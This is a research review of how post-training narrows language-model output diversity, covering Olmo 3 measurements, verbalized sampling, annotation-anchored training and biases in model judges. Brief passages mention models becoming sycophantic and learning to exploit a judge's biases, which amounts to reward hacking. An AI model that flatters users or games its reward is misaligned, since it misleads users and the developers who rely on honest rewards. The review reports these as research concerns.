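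This conditional version brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The gain for Llama is smaller when each method uses its best setting (1.53 against 1.33). The Llama answers also more than doubled in length, from 108 tokens to about 254, and their entropy, a measure of output diversity, generally fell. Matching preferences between pairs of answers evidently doesn't guarantee more varied answers overall. Because the method protects only text that is likely under the reference model, it may also fail to protect the unusual answers that most need it.

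**Separate control of entropy.** The KL penalty does two jobs. It rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, and it rewards it for writing answers that the reference model finds likely. Slocum and colleagues give each job its own weight. If β is the weight on staying close to the reference model and τ is the weight on entropy, the solution is

P(y | x) ∝ [P_ref(y | x)^β × e^(r(x, y))]^(1/τ).

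Setting τ equal to β gives standard training. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, raters split 60:40 between them, and β = 0.1, then raising τ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the majority response's share from 98% to 88%. Setting τ to 1 restores the 60% share.

The method makes rare answers less rare, but changing τ alone doesn't alter the order of the answers. An answer that is k times less likely than another under the reference model still needs a reward advantage of β ln k to become equally likely.

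Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with this method and compared it with DPO. When they asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Raising its temperature, which evens out the probabilities of individual tokens, added variety but also bits of nonsense. The new method gave similar variety with much less damage to the text. It also did better on difficult mathematics problems when the model had several attempts, and the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. The method worked best at moderate τ, since quality fell when τ was high.

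In inverse probability scaling, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of attempts in the current group that produced that outcome. Suppose a group of 16 attempts includes one correct answer 12 times and another twice. Each copy of the common answer gets 1/(12/16), or about 1.33, and each copy of the rare one gets 8. The rewards for each answer now total 16, so training no longer reinforces the common one more strongly.

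They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have many valid answers and a complete list of them. The model found 44% of the valid answers to problems about cause and effect, up from 16% with ordinary GRPO. The share rose from 32% to 90% for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from about 10% to 61% for logical rules. In a search for drug-like molecules, the method found 7,371 different high-scoring candidates, compared with 5,695 for the established method.

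These are the largest measured gains of the three, but they depend on telling when two outcomes are the same. In a group of 16 essays on voting copies, no two would have the same wording. Each would count as appearing once, so the method would increase every reward by the same factor and have no effect. Someone would first have to sort the essays by their conclusion or argument. In the grid experiment, the model kept visiting both places but still settled on a few of the routes to each. The equivalent for essays would be a model that reaches varied conclusions but always by the same arguments.

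GX-Chen and colleagues offer a different correction, which directly offsets the advantage of answers that were more likely before training. They set a threshold for what counts as a good answer and use the most likely good answer as an anchor. Any other good answer that is k times less likely than the anchor gets the anchor's reward plus β ln k, exactly the bonus it needs to become equally likely. They report higher quality and more diversity in both language models and models that design molecules.

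This works well if the threshold is reliable, for example when a program checks the answer. With a reward model, an odd answer that scores well by mistake would get one of the largest bonuses. And if raters undervalue unfamiliar arguments, a good but unusual answer may never reach the threshold.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that research on reinforcement learning with checkable answers has focused too much on the standard KL penalty, and that a different measure of distance can reduce the loss of diversity. This needn't conflict with the proof by Xiao and colleagues, because a different penalty may preserve more of the reference model's variety without making the trained model match its raters' preferences.

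All of these methods take the reward as given, so none removes a bias the reward model has learned from raters. Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward, by subtracting just enough from the reward for agreeing answers that training can't increase sycophancy. They prove that this is the smallest change that works, but they haven't tested it, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. One could correct typicality bias similarly, by subtracting an estimate of α log P from every reward. But this would also penalise answers for being easy to follow, unless the estimate separated familiarity from clarity.

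## Where variety is lost in post-training, and how much can be recovered

In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than preference training did, even though the usual preference-training objective turns small majorities into large ones. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, ranging from school mathematics and coding to stories and contested questions about values.

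The versions form three lines that start from the same base model. Models in the Think line reason at length before they answer, and those in the Instruct line answer directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

### What each stage removed

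For most tasks, the researchers took 500 prompts and sampled 16 answers to each. They used an embedding model to measure how much each pair of answers differed in meaning, and averaged these distances to get a diversity score. The score is 0 if all 16 answers mean the same thing and close to 1 if they have nothing in common. The base model averaged 0.32. The table shows how much of that each stage removed or restored.

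| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

By another measure, 16 answers from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct meanings, compared with about 1.8 for 16 answers from the finished Think or Instruct model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the finished Think model's answers contained only 1.3.

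After post-training, the models' stories were more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. A measure of varied vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Comparing only the wording would have missed this loss and suggested that post-training made the stories more varied.

RL-Zero kept much of the base model's variety partly because it changed the model so little. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, close to the base model's 56%, while Think solved 93%. A model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, and Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time.

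### Did narrow example answers cause the loss?

Karouzos and colleagues trace the difference between Think and Instruct to the example answers each learned from. Think's examples came from only two related models. Instruct learned from a similar number of examples, about 2.2 million, but from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. A model that imitates two similar models should end up with their limited range.

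Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, so the 38% in the table is the loss that remained after Instruct regained some. This arguably strengthens the case for breadth, since broader examples seem to have restored variety that narrower ones had removed. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the two sets of examples also differed in other ways. Instruct's had no written-out reasoning, for instance, and included practice at calling software functions.

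Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller controlled test in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 short synthetic stories, varying only the number of topics the stories covered (5, 14 or 48). The more topics the examples covered, the more the model covered in its own stories. Restricting the kinds of narrator had a similar effect. This is good evidence that training on a narrow range of examples narrows a model's output, at least in what its stories are about.

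Training on more examples doesn't help variety if the examples are narrow. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned on a standard collection of instructions and answers, the model's stories became less varied as the number of examples grew. Across the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the order reversed. A larger model can fit the example answers more closely, and this seems to include copying their narrowness.

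Broader fine-tuning examples also made little difference to Olmo 3's final variety. Instruct had more variety left after fine-tuning, but preference training then removed much of it, so the two lines finished with 38% and 34%. Broadening the examples without changing the later stages might only delay the loss.

### Switching off the reasoning

Reasoning at length may narrow a model's answers by leading it to the same conclusion each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning section, so the models had to answer immediately.

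On most tasks, the diversity of the final model's answers barely changed or fell. On GSM8K, for example, it went from 0.051 to 0.052. Accuracy dropped a good deal, from 88% to 56% on HumanEval's Python exercises. The researchers conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights and that switching to direct answers can't undo it.

They also write that suppressing the reasoning never restored variety, but their figures include three exceptions, all summarisation tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose from 0.091 to 0.220 for one set of news articles and from 0.092 to 0.167 for another.

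These summaries also got worse without reasoning. A model judge preferred Think's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries 38% of the time when Think used reasoning, but only 12.5% of the time when it didn't, compared with 26% for the base model. Some of the recovered variety may therefore be differences among bad summaries.

### Variety that disappears with the errors

If a model used to answer a sum with 12, 14 or 15 and now always answers 12, its answers have become less varied and nobody has lost anything. To separate this kind of loss from the harmful kind, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks on which a program can mark the answers. They measured diversity twice, over all 16 answers and then over the correct ones only, and in effect computed

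share of real narrowing = fall in diversity among correct answers / fall in diversity among all answers.

The share of the loss that was real narrowing depended heavily on the task. It was 83% on IFEval, whose prompts set conditions on the form of the answer that a program can check, and 57–64% on mathematics. On HumanEval it was less than 10%, so nearly all of the variety lost there was in programs that didn't work.

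The IFEval result makes sense, because an answer counts as correct if it has the right form, and its content can be almost anything. The base model's diversity on this task was 0.349 over all answers and 0.333 over the correct ones, so errors accounted for little of its variety. Think scored 0.196 and 0.187. (These averages imply that about 95% of the loss was real narrowing, not 83%. The two calculations may cover different prompts, but both put IFEval far above HumanEval.)

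The HumanEval figure is less reliable. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in any of 16 attempts, so the diversity of its correct programs was measured on at most 23 problems, which were probably among the easiest. An embedding model may also miss differences in how programs work. The researchers also compared the structure of correct programs on MBPP, another set of Python exercises. On a scale where 1 means no shared structure, the average difference between two programs was 0.93 for the base model and 0.59 for Think.

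*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) found both effects in older models based on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Its programming tasks described only the format of the input and left the model free to decide what to compute. This let the researchers run the programs and count two as different if their outputs differed. Preference-trained models produced a wider range of working programs than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but more of their working programs were duplicates.

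Suppose one model writes 8 working programs in 32 attempts, and 7 of them do different things. Another model, given the same number of attempts, writes 28 working programs that do 14 different things. The second model is more useful to someone who wants a range of programs because it produces twice as many different ones, even though half of its working programs are repeats.

Only a loss of variety among correct answers bears on whether training neglects unusual reasoning, because those answers include unusual but sound arguments, and losing bad arguments would be an improvement. Nobody can separate correct answers from incorrect ones for the question of the voting copies, because no program can mark the answers and competent people disagree about which ones are sound.

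Even the figures for correct answers are based only on the final text, not the reasoning behind it. A model that tried coordinates on a geometry problem, gave up on them and presented a classical proof would look the same as one that never thought of coordinates.

When a model's answers vary little, a user also gains less by asking several times. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers instead of the first raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Think had little room to improve, but its repeated attempts also added little new information. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made nearly every version of the model slightly worse, because that answer was often the misconception.

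### Contested questions

Some of the biggest losses were on questions about values. On a set of conversations about contested topics, both Think and Instruct kept only 22% of the base model's diversity. An embedding model may place two essays on the same topic close together even if they reach opposite conclusions, because they can share most of their vocabulary and structure. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models express a narrower range of opinions.

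Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Scores above 1 mean the answers contradict each other more than they agree. On the contested topics, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers had become much more alike overall but still tended to contradict one another. The researchers can't tell whether this reflects a real range of opinions or inconsistency, and they note that their measures don't identify which perspectives disappeared.

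Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, examined this more directly by testing whether a model can still take the other side when told to. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which the two options express opposing values such as individualism and collectivism. The training taught the models to choose the answers from one side only. The researchers then tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, topics that the training had left out.

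With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions, as intended. But as training continued, they also became worse at answering from the opposing side when the prompt described that side and told them to follow it. The same happened with RLHF and DPO, and a weaker KL penalty made the problem worse.

The models also could no longer recognise which of the two options matched the opposing view. On most questions where they failed to follow the instruction, they failed this test too, so they mostly weren't identifying the right answer and then declining to give it.

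The damage was surprisingly easy to repair. Dierking and colleagues took the final Llama-3.1 models, which scored close to zero on both tests, and trained them briefly on questions that asked only which option matched which view. After a small number of updates, both scores rose above 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. It seems very unlikely that so little training taught them the opposing values from scratch. (The recognition questions and the instructions have similar wording, so part of the gain may come from practice with that wording.)

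Some partly trained models that no longer picked the opposing option on a multiple-choice test could still write an argument for it. That ability also declined, but later in training, so a multiple-choice test can suggest that a model has lost a perspective it can still express.

This experiment is far more extreme than ordinary post-training, which combines many aims and rarely teaches that one side is always right. It shows that strong one-sided training can make a model less responsive to an unusual request, but it doesn't show how much this has happened in any deployed model.

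### Fine-tuned models can also be too varied

Most of this research treats lower diversity as the danger, and often measures it against the base model. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people instead, and found that models can have either too little or too much diversity.

They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. If 60% of people choose one answer and 40% the other, two randomly chosen people match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that gives the majority answer 98% of the time matches itself with probability 0.96. The ratio of the model's probability to the people's is about 1.85. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

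The researchers tested four small models that had already been tuned to follow instructions. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. On programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the programs. Both Gemma models were too uniform, but both Qwen models were more varied than the human solutions used as the standard.

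Some of that extra variety may have come from errors, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Still, the result contradicts the idea that post-training always leaves a model with too little variety.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. On the programming problems, models both above and below the human level moved towards it. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples could move a model further from the human level. Early in its fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B went from roughly the human level to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

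They also prove that the difference between the model's matching probability and the human one can't exceed

√KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1, so a model that predicts people's answers almost perfectly must also have almost the right amount of variety.

The guarantee is useful for multiple-choice surveys but not for essays. Divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.005 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 200 tokens, at which point the formula no longer limits the difference. A model can also have the right amount of variety but the wrong opinions. If it splits 40:60 where people split 60:40, its matching probability is the same as theirs, but the majority is reversed.

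These results fit the Olmo 3 study better than they might seem to, because in both, supervised fine-tuning moved the variety of a model's outputs towards that of its training examples. The survey data contained many people's answers to the same question, so training the model to match it restored a human range of answers. Ordinary post-training data often has only one answer per prompt, which another model may have written.

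### Asking for several answers at once

Users of a finished model can't change its training data, but they can change what they ask for. Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the size of typicality bias, propose a method called verbalized sampling:

1. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability.
2. The model writes the five jokes and puts a number next to each one.
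3. The user picks one of them, either at random or in proportion to the numbers, or repeats the request to collect more.
4. To get more unusual answers, the user can ask only for jokes with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.01.

The idea is that a model with a strongly peaked distribution gives its most likely reply to any request. If asked for one joke, it gives one particular joke. In an example from the paper, the model told the same joke about a mugged coffee all five times. Asking for five jokes at once produces more variety because the most likely reply is then a list, and a typical list of five jokes contains five different ones.

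The numbers are text the model generates, not probabilities taken from the network, so they may not match how often the model would actually produce each joke.

The researchers tested the method on creative writing with models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table gives the average diversity of meaning on a scale with a maximum of 100.

| | One answer per request | Plain list of five | List of five with probabilities |
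|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 for stories, 1.9 for poems and 2.1 for jokes, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

Most of this gain comes from asking for a list. A list of five without the probabilities achieved about 59% of the improvement for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. When people rated how different pairs of outputs were, on a scale from 1 to 4, the probabilities looked more useful for stories, which scored 2.74 with separate requests, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. For jokes, nearly all of the gain still came from the plain list, which raised the score from 1.83 to 2.93. Adding the probabilities raised it to 3.01.

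An independent test of verbalized sampling was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that the method does about as well as a plain request for all the answers to a question, or worse. With GPT-4o giving up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers. A version that also asked for probabilities covered 87.2%, and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. With a small Llama model, also asking for probabilities helped slightly. Asking for many answers in one reply seems to be the part of the method that reliably helps.

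The larger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller counterparts. The basic method lowered writing quality somewhat, especially in the smaller models, but a version that asked the model to think step by step before writing improved both quality and diversity in the larger ones.

Some evidence also suggests that the extra variety is substantive. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each method, then fine-tuned small models on the problems, using solutions from another model. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 27.2% on three mathematics tests before training. It scored 26.1% after training on problems written one at a time, 30.5% after training on problems from plain lists, and 32.7% with verbalized sampling. The benefit would probably have been smaller if the lists had only varied the names and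 numbers in the same few problems.

### Keeping the base model's range through training

Springer and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of variety instead of working around it afterwards. They observe that post-training changes both what a model writes about and how well it writes. Developers want to change the quality of the writing but often have no reason to change its subjects. Their method, annotation-anchored training, separates these two effects.

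During the first stage of training, another model adds short tags to each passage that describe its content, such as its topic, location and the people in it. The model in training learns to predict the tags and then the passage. During supervised fine-tuning, the example answers also have tags, but the developer leaves the tags out of the loss, so the model learns to write a good answer given the tags and gets almost no training in which tags to choose. When a user makes a request, the model first writes tags and then an answer that fits them. Because its choice of tags still comes mostly from the first stage, its answers should cover a range similar to that of the first-stage text.

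The ordinary base model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 8.56 for the variety of its stories. The score was 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method, which closed about 85% of the gap. Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was almost unchanged, at 62.3% against 62.4%.

That was the best of the three sizes tested. The same calculation gives about 73% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 56% for the one with 1 billion, so the results don't yet show a steady improvement with size. All three models are also tiny by current standards.

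The method needs tags from the start of training. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary fine-tuning and 7.67 for the full method. A developer would therefore have to repeat the most expensive part of training, and couldn't repair an existing model just by adding tags during fine-tuning.

Tags for topics and places don't directly make reasoning more varied. Springer and colleagues suggest that tags could instead describe a proof strategy or a key idea, but they leave this to future work. For the question about copied minds, one tag might specify an argument from the purpose of a vote and another an argument from identical twins. Someone would first have to decide which kinds of argument to distinguish, and the model that writes the tags would have to detect when an argument fits none of those kinds.

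*PRISM* (2026) describes another trained method, which lets a user draw out several different correct solutions on demand. On mathematics and code, it kept a model's attempts more varied during reinforcement learning than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did. Varied solutions are closer to varied reasoning than varied story settings are, but these are still problems whose answers a program can check.

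### Suppressed or gone?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't fix the loss of diversity on their own, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-trained models keep much of their diversity and that a better prompt can bring it out.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. A model's weights contain all its habits, including how it tends to tell the same joke when asked for one but five different jokes when asked for five. Karouzos and colleagues found that removing the reasoning mostly doesn't bring variety back. They didn't test asking for several answers at once, which Zhang and colleagues found helps after every stage of post-training.

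The repair experiment by Dierking and colleagues is the best evidence that training can suppress an ability without destroying it. A little training on a related task brought the ability back after the model had scored near zero, a result that would ordinarily suggest the ability was gone. Prompts alone evidently weren't enough, since the model had failed even when told exactly which view to take.

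Prompts also have limits in creative writing. Springer and colleagues asked post-trained models either to write several different stories in one reply or to brainstorm ideas first. Writing several stories together helped more, but neither approach made the stories as varied as those from the base models. Their attempt to add tags late in training also failed, but this is weaker evidence of permanent loss because they started with an ordinary base model that still wrote varied stories and had never learned to choose tags.

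So a good part of the missing variety is probably suppressed, though the prompts researchers have tried don't recover all of it. None of these experiments rules out recovering the rest with further training.

But even a complete recovery would only restore the variety the base model had. If a base model argues from the purpose of a vote in one answer out of a thousand, a set of 30 answers with the same variety would have only about a 3% chance of including that argument. Asking the model for answers below a stated probability might do better, because it asks for unusual answers directly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on poems, stories and jokes, where an unusual answer doesn't also need sound reasoning.

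## Whether model judges reward familiar text

Language models increasingly act as the raters in preference training. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Judges Matters* that developers now use model judges to rank models and select preference data. A judge's preferences can then become part of the reward. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* that a model may learn to exploit a judge's biases instead of improving its answers.

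Some researchers fear a feedback loop between model judges and the models trained on their verdicts. Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also makes the model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge, its verdicts will make the next model's writing even more predictable, and that model may then be used as a judge.

A judge with a fixed preference for familiar text could also drive a slower version of this loop. Suppose a judge picks the more predictable of two equally good answers 52% of the time, and a reward model learns this preference exactly. At β = 0.1, one round of preference optimisation turns an even split between the two answers into about 69:31 in favour of the more predictable one. If the trained model is the reference model for a second round, the split becomes about 83:17. So it matters both whether judges prefer familiar text and whether training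 strengthens that preference.

### Do judges prefer predictable text?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two models. They had models judge the same pairs, then grouped the pairs by how much more surprising one answer was than the other. Four of the six judges in this test favoured the less surprising answer more strongly than users did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models added later. For most judges, having written one of the answers made little difference.

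Comparing the judges with users helps account for a preference for clear writing, which tends to be predictable and which users presumably like too. But individual users' votes are noisy, which pulls their win rates towards 50%. A judge with the same taste but more consistent choices would therefore look more biased than the users.

The study's figure for GPT-4 is harder to interpret. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues take the difference, 0.52, as a measure of self-preference. However, users preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs and the other answer in only 278. If users vote for the worse answer by mistake 10% of the time, about 217 of those 278 votes would be mistakes, and a judge that always picked the better answer would score 0.78 on this measure.

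Awuni and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing judges with one another. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts and judged pairs of answers, but no model judged its own answers. The researchers checked, for example, whether the Qwen judge chose Qwen answers more often than the other three judges did. All four judges saw the same answers, so the quality of the answers cancels out. Each judge favoured answers from its own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

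Answers from a judge's own model family had an average surprise of 0.69 nats per token, compared with 1.38 for other answers. Adjusting for predictability reduced the judges' preference for their own family by 61%. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had about a 54% chance of winning, rather than 50%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since a shared style could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing.

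Other biases can affect verdicts more than familiarity does. In the same experiment, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places, more often than if they had been random. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that one judge's preferences correlated at only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in surprise. That judge also tended to favour English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in surprise was the same.

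### When the familiar answer is wrong

A judge can also favour a familiar *claim*. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) lists six biases of model judges, including familiar knowledge bias, which is a preference for an answer that states common knowledge over one that follows the instruction.

In one example, the question is what someone means by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The correct answer is that the speaker did not break the awkward silence. The tempting wrong answer is that the speaker overcame their nerves and started a conversation, which is the usual meaning of "breaking the ice".

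The test for this bias has only 12 items, each shown in both orders. GPT-4o chose correctly 23 times out of 24, Llama 3 70B 18 times and GPT-3.5 11 times. Auto-J, a model fine-tuned for judging, chose correctly five times. The researchers built their categories from cases where judges had failed, so these scores don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary use.

Zhou and colleagues count such failures as errors rather than biases, because the judge is wrong about whether an answer is correct, rather than swayed by something irrelevant such as its length. They therefore leave these failures out of their benchmark of 12 biases. On their view, a more capable judge should do better, which fits GPT-4o's score.

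For training, though, the result is the same, since the familiar wrong answer still gets the reward. The judge's mistake is much the same as giving the usual answer to an altered riddle, and a judge that makes it could give full marks to a model that has done so too.

General training against bias may not stop model judges from rewarding familiar text. Park and colleagues trained a reward model on examples in which the more appealing answer was wrong. Its total score on the six biases rose from 71% to 78%, but its score on familiar knowledge fell from 22 out of 24 to 14.

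There is also some evidence that judges respond less to new information about familiar material. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that judges of content safety kept most of their verdicts when given extra context. The verdicts they changed tended to be on samples whose words were rarer in a large collection of web text.

### Do judges prefer AI-written stories?

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people and one model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated them on 11 qualities from 1 to 5, without being told who had written them. Four of the qualities were:

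| | People on human stories | People on AI stories | Judge on human stories | Judge on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. People saw a clear difference on only two, and they also favoured the AI stories on those. For novelty, the judge's gap was 0.70 and the people's was 0.15. For overall creativity, the two gaps were almost identical. The judge's creativity gap was statistically significant because its scores barely varied, with every AI story getting a 5. Because so many stories were at the top of the scale, the judge's true preference could be larger than the measured gaps.

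It isn't clear that predictability explains the preference. Across all the stories, the judge gave lower scores to text that it found more surprising, especially for novelty and originality. But among the AI stories alone, the relationship was very weak and in the opposite direction. The overall pattern may therefore partly reflect other differences between Reddit posts and polished AI prose. (The human ratings have a complication of their own. Most of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the Italian versions of the human stories were translations by Gemini, which may have made the two groups more alike.)

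*The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that model judges favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as coming from a language model. A judge might therefore prefer the style of AI writing but give it a lower score if told where it came from.

### Does post-training give judges this taste?

All of these studies used finished models, so they can't show whether post-training created the preference or strengthened it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training. For each family, they used the base model (Mistral-7B for Zephyr) and the versions after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For OLMo-2, they also used the version after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

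Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The base model of the other family then measured how surprising the stories were. (The researchers included the prompt when measuring surprise. Without it, very short texts look unpredictable, because the first few words of any text are hard to guess. One OLMo-2 "story" consisted only of the word "Silence".)

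Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Because some of the judges were base models, the researchers didn't ask for a written verdict. They showed the judge two stories, labelled A and B, and an unfinished sentence saying which response was better, then compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged the results over both orders and fitted

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length),

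where p is the probability of picking the first story. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held fixed.

The table's third column is −100b, the judge's lean towards the more predictable story in percentage points per nat. The last two columns come from a separate test of whether the judge preferred a story to the same words in random order.

| Version | Surprise of its stories, compared with base | Lean towards predictable stories | Prefers intact story, asked which is "better" | Prefers intact story, asked which is "more creative" |
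|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | n/a | 5.7 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 fine-tuned | −9.2% | 4.8 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | 6.4 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | 6.9 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | n/a | −2.4 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr fine-tuned | −24.9% | −2.3 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | −7.6 | 98% | 40% |

The models writing the stories became more predictable, as feared, and nearly all of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, much like the loss of variety in Olmo 3. Each family's own stories also became more familiar to its trained model than to its base model, and this gap grew at each stage up to DPO.

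The judges barely changed in the predicted direction. From the base model to the final one, OLMo-2's lean towards predictable stories grew by 1.2 percentage points per nat. The two stories in a pair typically differed by about 0.4 nats per token, so the chance of picking the more predictable one rose by about half a percentage point. Zephyr's lean moved the other way. When the researchers used a different model to measure surprise, Zephyr's DPO judge drifted towards predictable stories, but again by only about half a percentage point.

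With only ten prompts, the test could have missed a larger change, so Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated an upper bound at 95% confidence. The increase could be as much as 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the widest pairs, and they warn that these bounds may be too optimistic. OLMo-2's base judge already favoured predictable stories by about 2.3 points on an average pair, so that preference could have roughly doubled. Even the original preference is slightly stronger than the 52% preference that drives the slow version of the loop.

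However, it is uncertain whether these judges prefer predictable text. The two stories in each pair always came from different stages of training, and models from later stages wrote more predictable stories. A judge that preferred later stories because they were better written would therefore appear to prefer predictability. When the researchers adjusted for stage, the measured preference of OLMo-2's base judge for predictable stories fell to 3.2 points per nat, and those of the DPO and final judges became slightly negative.

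### The attempt to separate predictability from quality

A cleaner test needs stories that come from one version of a model and are equally good but not equally predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce them with Zephyr in three ways:

- They asked for a story that the model would give less than a 10% probability. The results were no more surprising than ordinary stories, and possibly slightly less.
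- They raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, which increased surprise by 0.77 nats per token but made some stories incoherent. In one, a character asks why a river is missing from a map that shows it.
- They paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in surprise. The gap was only about 0.18 nats, and two of the four less predictable stories that they read also had serious breaks in logic.

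The researchers rated eight pairs from the second and third methods without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that also preferred the more predictable stories might be right, so they didn't run any judges on these pairs. The first result also suggests that verbalized sampling may not work with small models, since the one they used mostly produced melodrama when asked for something improbable.

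### What went wrong with "more creative"

Nik Khah and Bahreini used scrambled stories to check that a judge could recognise a story before they measured which stories it preferred. To pass, the judge had to choose the intact version over the scrambled one in at least 80% of 60 pairs.

Every version passed when asked which story was better, although a coding mistake made the question say "more better". The researchers retested two fine-tuned judges with the correct wording and got similar results. When they asked which story was more creative, both base models passed and all five trained models failed. Most of the trained models tended to answer "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's fine-tuned version instead chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The researchers suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

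Using such a judge to reward creativity could train a model to write nonsense. This is the opposite of the feared loop, and a developer who tested only for a bias towards predictable text would miss it. Passing the check also requires little of a judge. Even when asked which story was better, no judge reliably noticed that a story had been written for a different prompt, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 70%.

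### Larger judges and other kinds of writing

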